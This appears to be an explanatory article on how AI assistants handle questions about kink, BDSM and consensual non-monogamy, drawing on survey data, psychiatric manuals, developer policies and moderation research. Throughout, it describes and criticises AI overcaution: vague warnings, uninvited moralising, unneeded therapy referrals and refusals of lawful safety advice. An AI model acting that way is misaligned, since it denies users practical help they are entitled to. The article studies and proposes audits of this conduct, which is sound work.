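# AI assistance with kink, BDSM and consensual non-monogamy

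## Kink, polyamory and the questions people put to assistants

BDSM (bondage and discipline, dominance and submission, sadism and masochism) is a family of consensual practices that use restraint, power exchange or pain. Consensual non-monogamy, or CNM, is any arrangement in which all partners agree that sexual or romantic relationships with other people are allowed. The two have little in common as activities, but both depart from what most people expect of a couple, and both raise practical questions that a person may not want to ask a doctor or a friend.

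Some people ask an AI assistant about kink or polyamory. An AI assistant here means a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI. The assistant may answer directly, refuse or hedge. Hedging means adding a warning, disclaimer or referral, or changing the subject. The caution sometimes matches a real danger and sometimes expresses a view about monogamy or respectable sex. Telling the difference requires some knowledge of the practices, how many people take part in them, and why assistants give cautious answers.

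### The vocabulary

Kink is a broader term than BDSM. Rehor (2015), in *Sensual, Erotic, and Sexual Behaviors of Women from the “Kink” Community*, also includes exhibitionism, voyeurism and fetishism under kink. People in the kink community call conventional sex "vanilla", but Larva and Rantala (2024) point out in *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* that sex one person regards as mainstream may be kinky to another.

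Most BDSM involves a difference in power that the partners set up on purpose. The systematic review *Bondage-Discipline, Dominance-Submission and Sadomasochism (BDSM) From an Integrative Biopsychosocial Perspective* (De Neef, Coppens and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual names for the roles. The dominant provides orders, structure or stimulation, and the submissive follows the orders, accepts the restraint or receives the stimulation. A switch moves between the two roles, depending on the partner and the context. In a survey of 202 practitioners that the review covers, about 41% identified as a submissive, slave or bottom, 28% as a dominant, master or sadist, and 22% as a switch.

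A scene is a bounded session of BDSM, usually negotiated beforehand. Suppose two people agree that one will tie the other's wrists and spank her. They settle how hard, rule out marks that would show at work, and choose a safeword, which either can say to stop everything immediately. An unusual word works better than "no" because pretend protest may be part of the scene. Afterwards, they take off the rope and move on to aftercare, which may include water, a blanket, some talk, and a message the next day to ask how the other person feels. Practitioners also have named ethical standards, chiefly "safe, sane and consensual" (SSC) and "risk-aware consensual kink" (RACK).

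Larva and Rantala describe pain in BDSM as more often a tool for producing the power dynamic, and count outsiders' tendency to see pain as central among the common misconceptions. BDSM doesn't always involve sex. In an unpublished survey of 363 members of online BDSM forums, De Neef and colleagues found that 70% always or regularly combined the two, 23% did so occasionally and 7% never did. A question about rope may therefore have no sexual content. The term alone also doesn't establish how dangerous an act is, since it covers blindfolds and ice cubes as well as needles and electricity.

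Types of CNM differ mostly in how the partners treat love. *Desire, Familiarity, and Engagement in Polyamory*, by Moors, Gesselman and Garcia (2021), describes partners in open relationships as typically having sex with others independently, while swingers typically do so together, by swapping partners or in group sex. People in both arrangements tend to rule out romantic love with outsiders, although friendships are common. Polyamory allows several loving relationships at once. It may involve a "primary" partner and "secondary" ones, three people who are all involved with one another, or a closed group whose members stay faithful to the group (polyfidelity). In some couples, one partner is polyamorous and the other monogamous.

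All of these differ from cheating because the people involved have agreed to them, and that agreement matters a great deal to practitioners. In *Consensual Non-monogamy as a Practice, Stigma, and Social Movement*, Griffith (2024) interviewed 44 practitioners and found that most defined what they did by emotional intimacy and morality rather than sex. Griffith also examines mononormativity, the treatment of monogamy as the only good or true form of relationship.

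Kink and consensual non-monogamy overlap, at least among people who are active in kink organisations. Of the 1,383 women who told Rehor about their relationships, about 40% ticked a box for polyamory, an open relationship or polyfidelity, and fewer than 15% ticked "monogamous". Rehor recruited through kink events and online forums, so the figures don't describe the general public.

### How many people do these things

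Estimates for BDSM run from about 2% of adults to nearly half, and most of the spread comes from how researchers asked. An Australian telephone survey of 19,307 people, which De Neef and colleagues review, asked only whether respondents had been involved in "B&D or S&M" in the last 12 months. About 2% of men and 1.4% of women said yes. Holvoet, Huys and colleagues (2017), in *Fifty shades of Belgian gray*, showed 1,027 Belgian adults an online list of 54 activities. Of these adults, 46.8% had tried at least one, but the list included blindfolds and ice cubes, and only 7.6% identified as BDSM practitioners. People are more likely to say yes when asked about specific acts rather than a label, or about a lifetime rather than a year, and they may well be more likely to say yes online than by telephone.

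A US survey distinguishes most clearly between wanting, trying and doing. In 2015, Herbenick, Bowling and colleagues asked a nationally representative probability sample of 2,021 adults whether particular acts appealed to them and how recently they had done them (*Sexual diversity in the United States*, 2017). On non-monogamy, Moors and colleagues surveyed 3,438 single American adults about polyamory, and *Non-consensual and Consensual Non-monogamy in Norway* reports what Norwegians said about sex outside a marriage or cohabiting relationship.

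| Practice and sample | Appeal or fantasy | Ever tried | Recent or regular | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying up or being tied up, US adults | 29.3% | 21.1% | 4.5% in past year, 1.3% in past month | Herbenick and colleagues |
| Spanking or being spanked, US adults | 28.4% | 31.9% | 17.2% in past year, 8.1% in past month | Herbenick and colleagues |
| BDSM party or dungeon, US adults | 7.0% | 3.4% | 1.1% in past year, 0.3% in past month | Herbenick and colleagues |
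| Any of 54 BDSM activities, Belgian adults | 22% (fantasy only) | 46.8% | 12.5% regularly | Holvoet and colleagues |
| Polyamory, single US adults | 16.8% | 10.7% | – | Moors and colleagues |
| Agreed sex outside a marriage or cohabitation, Norway | – | 3.1% of men, 2.6% of women | – | *Non-consensual and Consensual Non-monogamy in Norway* |
| Open relationship, US adults with a partner | – | – | 1.6% in past year | Herbenick and colleagues |

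About a fifth of Americans have tied someone up or been tied up during sex, and about one in eighty did so in the month before the survey. Most people who have tried bondage therefore have little experience with it. They have also had little chance to learn from others, since 3.4% had ever gone to a BDSM party and 3.6% had ever taken a class or workshop about sex. If the people who ask assistants about rope resemble those surveyed, which is a reasonable assumption, many are beginners with no experienced friend to consult.

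More people had tried spanking than found it appealing. Half of women aged 25 to 29 had spanked or been spanked in the past year, compared with fewer than 1% of women in their sixties. The data are more than ten years old, and practice may have changed since. *How common is rough sex?* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a newer nationally representative American study, which found that choking and spanking were widespread, particularly among younger people, and that a significant share of adults had experienced such acts without consenting.

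The Belgian figures need more caution than the American ones. Of 8,041 people invited, 2,764 opened the survey and 1,027 finished it. The invitation mentioned only "a special theme", so distaste for the topic could not have stopped people from opening the survey, but it could have led some of the 1,737 who didn't finish to quit. Holvoet and colleagues compared finishers with some of those who had answered at least 18 items before quitting, and found little difference in their interests. That check covers at most 8% of the people who dropped out.

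Estimates of non-monogamy vary just as widely. Moors and colleagues cite earlier surveys in the United States and Canada in which about one person in five had at some time been in a consensually non-monogamous relationship, and 4–5% of people in relationships were in one at the time. *A Narrative Review of the Dichotomy Between the Social Views of Non-Monogamy* gives similar ranges, 3–7% currently and up to 25% ever. The Norwegian lifetime figure is only about 3%, but that survey asked only about sex with someone else while married or cohabiting. A woman who had an open relationship at 22 with a man she didn't live with would count in the North American surveys but not in the Norwegian one. Moors and colleagues also defined "desire" for polyamory broadly. They counted anyone who ticked at least one of five statements, which included having fantasised about it and being willing to consider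 it if it were more socially acceptable, so the 16.8% is best read as openness to the idea.

In the Norwegian data, 26.3% of men and 17.8% of women reported sex outside the relationship without their partner's consent, far more than reported agreed arrangements. An assistant told only that a partner has another lover therefore has some reason to suspect an affair, but it no longer does once the user says that everyone agreed.

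### What the psychiatric manuals say

Medicine has a long history of treating these interests as symptoms. In *Psychopathia Sexualis* (1886), Richard von Krafft-Ebing collected more than 200 clinical cases and, according to Rehor, judged all non-reproductive sexual expression perverse. Freud's theories continued this view, and De Neef and colleagues report that research in the 1970s and 1980s tended to focus on non-consensual sadism and on deaths. Research drawn from clinics, courts and mortuaries could reveal little about people who were content and unhurt.

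Psychiatry has since narrowed what it counts as a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5 (2013), distinguishes a paraphilia, which is an intense and persistent unusual sexual interest, from a paraphilic disorder. A paraphilia becomes a disorder only if it causes the person distress or impairment, or if satisfying it harms other people or puts them at risk of harm. The association adds that the distress must be personal and not merely a response to society's disapproval. Someone who enjoys masochism and is untroubled by it therefore has at most a paraphilia, not a disorder.

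The World Health Organization went further with the ICD-11, the eleventh edition of its international classification of diseases, which it adopted in 2019 and brought into effect in 2022. The new edition dropped the previous one's diagnosis of sadomasochism but kept one for coercive sexual sadism, where the other person does not consent. A residual category can still apply to consensual behaviour, but only if the person suffers marked distress that does not simply come from other people's rejection, or if the behaviour carries a significant risk of injury or death.

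Critics think the American manual should have gone further. Holvoet and colleagues object that sexual masochism disorder and sexual sadism disorder still mark the interests as potentially deviant, which can have consequences in a custody case, and they note that the manual listed homosexuality until 1973. But distress is not rare. In a sample of students and online participants, *What's God Got to Do With It?* found that 23.8% had a masochistic interest at least as strong as their conventional ones, and nearly half of these people (11.1% of the sample) also reported distress. For sadism, the figures were 10.5% and 4.3% of the sample. However, a questionnaire is much less precise than a clinical diagnosis.

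By contrast, a Dutch study that Larva and Rantala describe found that 902 BDSM practitioners were less neurotic and less sensitive to rejection than 432 non-practitioners, and reported greater well-being. The study was correlational, so it cannot show that BDSM benefited them; secure people may find it easier to take up. Both results fit the manuals' current position well enough. An assistant is working from the older view if it recommends therapy to anyone who mentions masochism, but not if it does so because the user has described real distress.

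### Requests for advice, and where a cautious answer comes from

People with these interests do not talk about them much. Among the Belgians who reported an interest in BDSM, Holvoet and colleagues found that about a quarter had told a friend and fewer than 5% had told a family member. It is easy to see the attraction of asking a machine. The requests fall into roughly five kinds, and these invented examples are typical:

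- Physical safety: how tight can a rope around the wrists be, and what does it mean if a thumb starts to tingle?
- Negotiation: what should a couple agree on before their first spanking scene?
- Relationship advice: a man whose wife has a second partner gets jealous on the nights she is away, and wants to know how to cope without ending the arrangement.
- Disclosure: should a woman tell her sister that she is polyamorous before the sister meets both partners?
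- Worry about abuse: a submissive asks whether it is normal for her dominant to ignore the safeword and tell her that a real submissive would not need one.

Each of these people wants information or judgement to act on, whereas someone who asks for erotica or sexual role-play wants the text itself, to enjoy. That taste is common (57% of the American adults surveyed by Herbenick and colleagues had read erotic stories), but a company may decline to serve it because of its users' ages, its brand image or other concerns of its own. Those reasons don't apply to the question about the tingling thumb. A request is usually for advice if a bad answer would be one that is false or leaves out something the person needed, and for erotica if a bad answer would be a dull one. Some requests are hard to classify, such as one for things a nervous dominant could say during a scene, or for a short story in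 which the knots have to be right. Asking whether a warning matches a danger makes sense only for advice.

Caution can get into an answer in four ways. First, developers train their models on human ratings. People compare draft answers and mark the better one, the developer fits a second model to predict those marks, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. If raters tended to prefer answers with a warning whenever sex came up, the assistant will learn to warn about sex, even though nobody wrote such a rule. Second, developers shape the model's behaviour with written rules of conduct, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Third, a company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and the user normally never sees. These might bar sexual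 topics in a homework helper or invite them in a sexual health service. Fourth, separate filters scan the question or the answer and block or delete text, sometimes after part of the reply has appeared.

A filter of that kind usually either passes a text or blocks it, so a hedge, such as a paragraph suggesting couples therapy, almost always comes from the ratings, the rules or the company's instructions. A flat refusal could come from any of these or from the filter, and the user has no reliable way to tell which. The same model may answer a question about wrist ties in one company's app and refuse it in another's.

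## Warning of injury and expressing disapproval

Users can't see which part of a system produced a hedge, but they can compare it with the activity and ask what explains it. A hedge is risk-based if the explanation is a danger of the activity, and normative if it is disapproval of the activity. The disapproval may come from the developer, the people who rated draft answers, or a public that the developer doesn't want to offend. The difference is often hard to tell from the wording, since "for your safety" can introduce either a warning about a trapped nerve or a suggestion that people in healthy relationships don't want to be tied up.

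### Three tests for a hedge

A warning about risk should name a specific harm, so that readers know what might happen and how to prevent it. They can learn both from "Rope across the inside of the wrist can press on a nerve" but neither from "Bondage can be dangerous."

The strength of a warning should fit both the likelihood and the severity of the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one spanking in three leaves a bruise that fades within a week, and one session in 10,000 of another practice kills someone. The bruise is thousands of times more likely and needs perhaps a sentence, but the other practice should get a much stronger warning because it can kill.

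Finally, an assistant should treat kink the same way it treats equally dangerous activities that nobody finds shocking. If it explains how to start indoor climbing and adds two lines about checking the harness, then a question about similarly dangerous rope bondage should get about two lines as well. Unlike the other two tests, this one requires a second answer for comparison.

When risk doesn't adequately justify a warning as written, that alone doesn't prove disapproval, because a crude rule or a badly trained model can also produce a pointless warning.

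### Rope, spanking and an open marriage

Suppose a man asks how to tie his girlfriend's wrists to a headboard, and the assistant replies, "Leave room for a finger or two under the rope, and keep safety scissors within reach. If her hand tingles or goes numb, untie it at once. Don't leave her alone while she is tied." This reply warns of injury without expressing disapproval. Every sentence addresses an identifiable harm and gives an action that reduces it. The warning is short for an injury that can last beyond the evening, and a climbing instructor would talk about a harness in much the same way.

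A couple who want to try spanking ask an AI assistant for advice, and it replies, "Spanking can bruise, so keep to the fleshy part of the buttocks and avoid the lower back. Because impact play can be psychologically harmful, speak to a doctor or therapist before you begin." The first sentence is an acceptable warning of injury. The second reads as disapproval because it names no particular psychological harm and tells the couple to see a professional before trying something that about a third of American adults have done. It would also be a double standard if the same assistant let a beginner join a boxing class without seeing a therapist. If one partner had mentioned taking blood thinners, though, advice to ask a doctor would be specific and sensible.

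In the third and harder case, a husband says that he and his wife have agreed to open their marriage and asks what they should settle first. The assistant answers: "Opening a marriage often leads to jealousy and separation. Consider what is missing from your relationship, and see a couples therapist before going further." The reply names specific harms, but the claim that they happen "often" needs evidence, and "what is missing" assumes a defect that the husband didn't report. The reply also leaves out the most concrete risk, sexually transmitted infection, and the usual precautions of condoms and testing. For comparison, one could ask the assistant what a couple should settle before having a baby or moving abroad for one partner's job, which can also strain a marriage. If it answers those questions with a useful list and no referral, it has treated the open marriage differently. This comparison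 is looser than the one for rope because there is no common unit for the harm that a move and a second partner might do to a marriage.

### The charmed circle

In her essay *Thinking Sex* (1984), the anthropologist Gayle Rubin argued that modern Western societies rank sexual acts by respectability. She drew the ranking as two rings. The inner ring, the "charmed circle", holds sex that is heterosexual, married, monogamous, procreative and vanilla, between two people of the same generation, at home, with no pornography, sex toys or payment. The outer ring holds the opposites, including sadomasochism, promiscuity and group sex. People inside the circle are presumed to be mentally healthy and of good character, while people outside it are suspected of being neither.

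Rubin also named a "fallacy of misplaced scale", the habit of giving sexual differences far more weight than other differences. People argue about diet, for example, but rarely with as much alarm as they show about unusual sexual tastes. An assistant would be making this error if it recommended therapy to someone who enjoys spanking but a gym to someone who boxes.

The circle describes attitudes and can't show that any given caution is mistaken. Rubin's outer ring includes sex across generations, and the objection to an adult's having sex with a child has nothing to do with respectability. To show that hedging on kink is normative, a critic needs a longer argument:

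1. Assistants hedge more on kink and non-monogamy than on conventional sex and marriage.
2. Differences in danger don't account for the extra hedging.
3. No other reason accounts for it that would apply equally to conventional sex.
4. The extra hedging follows the charmed circle, and grows as a practice moves further outside it.
5. Disapproval is therefore the best explanation.

To test the first premise, researchers need to ask the assistant the same question in a kinky and a conventional version. One bad answer proves little, because the assistant may hedge on everything. The second premise is false for part of BDSM, since strangulation can kill and rope can injure nerves. It is much more secure for questions that carry no physical risk, such as how three partners should share a calendar. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each practice, because a verdict on "kink" as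 a whole would be meaningless.

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Each rival explanation predicts a different pattern of caution:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger of injury | More caution about strangulation than about blindfolds | Vague warnings, or therapy referrals for harmless acts |
| A blanket rule on sexual content | Equal caution about an explicit question on vanilla sex | Hedges on questions with no sexual content |
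| Uncertainty about the user's age | Equal caution about vanilla sex, and less once the user is known to be an adult | Hedges to known adults |
| Legal exposure | More caution where an injury could lead to a lawsuit | Moral advice about lawful, low-risk choices |
| Reputational exposure | More caution about whatever would look shocking in a headline | Very little |

Reputational exposure is hard to distinguish from disapproval as an explanation for hedging. The two predict almost exactly the same pattern, because an answer about kink embarrasses a company only if people disapprove of kink. Staff may have no objection to bondage themselves and still pass on other people's objections, and the resulting hedge is normative by the definition above.

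### What OpenAI's rules permit

Developers publish rules for their models, which give some evidence of motive. OpenAI's first set, *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024), included a flat rule against responding with NSFW ("not safe for work") content. The term refers to material that would be embarrassing in an office and covers kinky and vanilla content alike, which fits the blanket-rule explanation. A separate list of default behaviours included helping without overstepping and not trying to change anyone's mind, so unrequested moral advice was inconsistent with OpenAI's defaults from the beginning.

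OpenAI loosened the position in February 2025. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", alongside safeguards against real harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, lists only sexual content involving minors as prohibited outright. Erotica became "sensitive" content, which the model could produce in appropriate contexts. The model could also translate or otherwise transform sensitive text that a user supplied.

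OpenAI has revised the spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the September 2025 update replaced the old style of refusal with "safe completion", which OpenAI expected to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. The next two updates dealt mainly with mental health and teenagers. The newest, dated August 18, 2026, covers topics including relational conversations with teenagers and the handling of false premises. None of these entries describes a change to the rule on erotica for adults, though each also mentions smaller edits.

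The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to users (OpenAI, 2025). It also discourages paternalism and makes as many instructions as possible "guidelines", which context can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the default against swearing. By the same logic, someone who asks how to negotiate a spanking scene has overridden any default that would steer the conversation towards tamer subjects.

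OpenAI also promises that its own products will provide easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information". Instructions for releasing a tied wrist surely qualify, so refusing to give them would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rules, whatever one thinks of kink. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle, but does not require them to.

Written rules are still weak evidence of how models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes the spec as a target, not a claim that its models already behave that way. That same month, OpenAI advertised an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, as reducing unnecessary dead ends and caveats, which suggests that excess caution was a known fault. The announcement doesn't mention sex, so it doesn't show whether the update also reduced caveats about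 rope bondage.

### Adult mode and the user's age

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date, and in March 2026 it put this "adult mode" on indefinite hold. The plan concerned text that people read for enjoyment, so we can infer little about practical advice from its suspension. The plan does lend some support to the explanation from age, since OpenAI was willing to allow erotica if it knew the user was an adult.

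OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model refuses sexualised immersive role-play, among other things. In August 2026, OpenAI released a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version does not talk about sex, according to Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026).

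An adult whom the software mistakes for a 16-year-old may get no help with a wrist tie. Disapproval of kink would be a poor explanation for that refusal, because ChatGPT should also refuse the same user's questions about ordinary intercourse. Age is a much weaker explanation when ChatGPT treats the user as an adult. It is also a poor explanation for advising a man to see a couples therapist when he has just said that he has been married for twenty years.

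### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other developers have written more about explicit material than about advice. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibited sexually explicit content, under which it separately listed depictions of sex acts and content related to sexual fetishes or fantasies. Read literally, the second item could cover safety advice for a rubber enthusiast. The separate mention may reflect a dislike of fetishes, or it may only be there to cover fetish stories that contain no sex act.

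Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, counts needless caveats and uninvited moralising as failures. Under its guidance, Claude should lean towards the user's autonomy when a lawful activity endangers only the user. Most kink involves a second person, so the partner must also have consented for this principle to apply clearly.

Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allows for educational, scientific and artistic exceptions. A question about rope safety would seem to be permitted. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models prohibits sexual solicitation and content intended to promote bodily harm. It doesn't address pain that both partners want, so readers could disagree about whether it covers caning. None of these policies has a specific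 rule for advice on lawful BDSM or non-monogamy, so the handling of such requests depends on the model, the raters and the filters.

### What moderation scales measure

The scales that researchers build for filters are more explicit, because someone has had to decide item by item what counts as harmful. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, created a filter that rates an assistant's answers on eleven topics, from level 1 (low risk) to level 4 (extreme risk). These are some of their placements:

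| Level | Sexual content | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Educational resources on sexual wellness | Mentions of rope or knives as possible weapons |
| 2 | General, non-graphic instructions on sex; prejudiced or judgmental opinions about sex | General references to methods of self-harm, without actionable detail |
| 3 | Non-graphic mentions of "extreme" sexual activity; advertisements for condoms and sex toys | Advice on how to injure someone; instructions for sexual assault |
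| 4 | Graphic descriptions of "extreme" sex, such as sexual enslavement | Detailed instructions for suicide |

A condom advertisement is rated at the same level as instructions for assault, which can't be based on an estimate of injury, because condoms prevent disease. Yin and colleagues tailor the levels to each topic, so a 3 for sex may not be meant to equal a 3 for violence, but they use the same terms for risk throughout. The sexual scale seems to measure how unwelcome a text would be in a company's product, especially if children might read it. That would fit its origins, since the researchers drew partly on content guidelines from Microsoft and Salesforce. They also define the lowest level partly by what is harmless for all audiences, including children.

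Yin and colleagues judge severity on seven dimensions, none of which is consent. They don't define "extreme", and their one example of it, sexual enslavement, is a grave crime when real but an agreed role in some BDSM relationships. They also list "enjoying someone else's pain" as a subtopic of hate and discrimination, which, applied literally, would cover a sadist whose partner consents.

One of the scale's seven dimensions is attitude, and a response that warns against its subject counts as less severe than one that is neutral or supportive. Two answers could give identical instructions for a spanking, and the one with an added sentence of disapproval could receive a lower severity rating. If a developer then rewarded its model for low ratings, the model would learn to add the sentence. This is hypothetical, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that any major assistant uses their scale. But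 it shows how a system could acquire normative hedges even though everyone involved believed they were reducing harm.

Their experiments also tested a simpler filter on 988 test answers. The probability it assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly related to how severe the answer was, so a high score from such a filter is poor evidence that a text is dangerous.

Labels cause a similar problem in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026). Zeng, Hasan and He searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for users' abuse of chatbots, using lists of word patterns, one of which they call "sexual coercion". It catches requests to "write", "describe" or "give me" something "kinky", "erotic" or "sexual", so "give me a kinky idea for our anniversary" would match. That request doesn't coerce anyone, and it is unclear how a user could sexually coerce a program in the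 ordinary sense of the word.

An AI model acting as judge approved 57 of 78 sampled matches in this category (73.1%). Its instructions were to approve a match if the user personally addressed the assistant and performed the kind of speech that the category targets. At most, then, the figure shows that the patterns are fairly good at finding requests for sexual material. No human checked the judge's decisions on this category. Zeng and colleagues nearly concede the point about labels, since they also call the category "solicitation pressure" and say that nobody has independently validated their scheme.

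Complaints about hedging can also be labeled as mistreatment. "Stop moralizing" matches a pattern for "demanding speech", and "without any disclaimers" matches one for jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its rules. The judge rejected most of the "demanding speech" matches, and Zeng and colleagues say the disclaimer pattern is among the first they would tighten. The paper recommends screening users' opening messages as an efficient way to filter training data. A developer who used these lists to do so would discard polite requests about kink along with the abuse, and the next model would be trained on fewer examples of people discussing kink normally.

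### Objections from queer artists

Some users have objected to the word "safety" itself. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks and held weekly discussions with them. One participant, who makes homoerotic art, reported that GPT-4 "really broke" when he brought up eroticism, bondage or kink. It refused when he asked for more explicit versions of some love poems. He later used the model to plan an imaginary queer technology company and found that its replies about sex and kink dwelt on safety. He accepted that there was a risk but saw it as part of being queer and of wanting to be loved in one's own way. He concluded that the models "really couldn't imagine" queer intimacy.

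Some participants suspected that the makers had designed the models for the workplace. The same artist asked who decides what is "safe for work", and why that should exclude a queer perspective. The participants' suspicion is consistent with the wording of OpenAI's first rule and with the business guidelines behind BingoGuard.

The refusals are limited evidence of disapproval. Taylor and colleagues didn't submit matching heterosexual requests, so a blanket rule against explicit writing would explain the refused poems equally well. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of 2,092 prompts, but some of those concerned the police or named copyrighted styles. Many of the artists were also trying to break the models. OpenAI has replaced both models since the researchers deployed them in February 2024.

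Two smaller observations are harder to explain by a blanket rule against sexual content. When the homoerotic artist entered only the word "intimacy" 24 times, DALL-E 3 refused five times and never produced a same-sex couple. Another participant asked GPT-4 for queer poetry and received lines about hidden love. She asked for a version without shame, and then for one "without moral judgment". Neither the artist's prompt nor her request for queer poetry was explicit, so a rule about sexual content could hardly have produced the shame in the poem. Her last request would match the jailbreaking pattern used by Zeng and colleagues.

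### Users with traditional views

If some hedges do express disapproval, a developer could defend them on the grounds that many of its users disapprove too. The Decoder quotes Joanne Jang of OpenAI as saying that no single model can have standards of behaviour that everyone in the world will love. Presenting an open marriage as one option among several is also not fully neutral, because someone who believes that marriage requires fidelity will see it as taking a side.

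An assistant that avoids expressing disapproval can still impose a view, most clearly when the user hasn't accepted the practice. For example, a woman might write that her husband wants to open their marriage and that she feels sick about it. She may want help saying no, and coaching her through jealousy would impose a view as much as lecturing her on fidelity would. The assistant can ask what she wants or help her state her objection.

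The argument for expressing disapproval is much weaker when the user has already chosen. Traditional users rarely see the answer to someone else's question about rope bondage, so a hedge in it protects them from very little. If they want advice in keeping with their faith, they can ask for it, and the assistant can give it without adding it to everyone else's answers. The developer has a better argument on commercial grounds, because it may lose customers or face a boycott if screenshots of its kink advice circulate, and it has no duty to offer every service. That would justify a narrower product more readily than a misleading answer.

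A church could openly instruct its marriage-counselling app to recommend monogamy, and users would know whose opinion they were getting. If a general-purpose assistant words the same recommendation as a warning about harm, it misleads the husband in the earlier example about the evidence. He can disregard a moral opinion he doesn't share, but he has reason to act on a safety warning, so he may cancel his plans or pay for therapy.

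## Comparing answers to kink and conventional versions of the same question

Researchers can test whether an assistant hedges more on kink with a paired-prompt audit. They write two questions that differ only in the feature being tested, put both to the same model, and compare the answers. For example, the first question might be "My girlfriend and I want to try spanking tonight. How should we start?" and the second might be the same with "massage" in place of "spanking." If the model regularly recommends a therapist in response to the first but never to the second, the change of activity must be responsible.

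Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for kink or consensual non-monogamy. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2026, for audits of kink, mononormativity and excessive refusals on kink, found none. Earlier searches hadn't found any either. The December searches didn't cover medical journals or the news, so they could have missed an audit published there.

### From matched questions to coded answers

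Some features are easy to swap without changing anything else. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) swapped the characters' names in film dialogue and kept the lines identical, so only the names could explain a change in a model's prediction. For one conversation between a wife and husband, the model Llama2-7B predicted a romance when the names were of different genders, but not when they were of the same gender.

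Kink questions are harder to match with conventional ones, because changing "massage" to "spanking" changes the activity and its risks as well as its respectability. An auditor can still match the rest of the question, including its length, tone and level of detail. Phrasing is especially important, since "Is it OK to spank her?" invites a moral judgement and "How do I massage her?" doesn't. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) examined how the form of a question affects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in models' romantic advice. It instructed the models to keep each answer to 100 tokens, or about 75 words. An audit of hedging should avoid such a limit, which could leave no room for either the warnings or the useful advice.

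The auditor then asks each question several times, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may add a warning one time but not the next. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, shows how large such an audit can be. Its 285 prompts combined 19 case descriptions with three kinds of asker and five requests. Each of 41 models answered every prompt three times, for a total of 35,055 answers.

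Coders record whether each answer refuses, warns of a harm, refers the user to a professional, or makes an unrequested moral remark. They also record how much usable content it contains, which only someone who knows the practice can judge. One answer could have several of these features, for example by explaining where to spank, warning against hitting the kidneys, recommending a therapist and adding that real intimacy is gentle.

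The codebook in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can help classify the moral remarks. It distinguishes refusals that cite the company's rules ("I'm not allowed to discuss that") from refusals that call the request itself wrong ("Hitting a partner is never acceptable"). It also has a code for a "normative suggestion", which proposes a different action as morally better than the one the user asked about. This code would apply if a couple asked how to open their marriage and the assistant told them to rebuild their own intimacy instead.

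Two of the researchers independently coded 100 answers. They agreed perfectly on whether the model had complied and on the reason for any refusal, and almost perfectly on the finer features. They then used GPT-5.5 to apply the same codes to 3,200 answers from 16 models. On refusals, GPT-5.5 matched the human coding 91% of the time for explicit condemnation but only 81% of the time for normative suggestions. This was its lowest accuracy on any feature, and normative suggestions matter a great deal in a kink audit.

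Li and colleagues chose prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, and coded reasons and moral remarks only when the model didn't comply. A kink audit would have to apply those codes to helpful answers too, because an assistant can give good instructions and still moralise. It should also keep a separate code for requests that a filter blocks before the model answers, as happened with 2% of the requests Li and colleagues sent.

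Searching for stock phrases takes less work than either method but is far less accurate. A list of "refusal strings" in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) includes "harm reduction", "self-care" and "awesome coffee" along with "I cannot assist", so a detailed answer about rope bondage that mentioned harm reduction would count as a refusal.

Counting refusals by phrase matching can produce large errors. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) put 2,612 open-ended questions about mental health care to 14 models and counted refusals both by phrase matching and with another model as judge. Phrase matching gave refusal rates of 58% to 97%, while the judge gave 1% to 38%. For SQPsychLLM-8B, a model trained on therapy dialogues, the rates were 97.4% and 1.2%.

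Even an accurate refusal rate is a poor measure of ethical quality. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as ethical if it met a basic standard of quality and broke no rule in eight categories, including misinformation and disrespect. Baichuan-m1-14B refused 8.8% of questions and answered 78.3% ethically. SQPsychLLM-8B refused even less often but answered only 9.7% ethically, partly because fewer than half of its answers met the quality standard. The models were small and another model judged the answers, so the scores may not carry over to the leading assistants. But refusal rates have the same limitation for kink, because an assistant could answer every question about wrist ties and never mention the risk of nerve injury.

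Ideally, coders should not know which version of a question an answer responds to, because someone who dislikes kink, or campaigns for it, may see what they expect. This is difficult when the answer names the practice, such as spanking, but the auditor can replace those words with "the activity" and shuffle the answers. Some coders will still guess correctly from other details, such as a reference to buttocks, so it is worth asking them to guess and reporting how often they were right.

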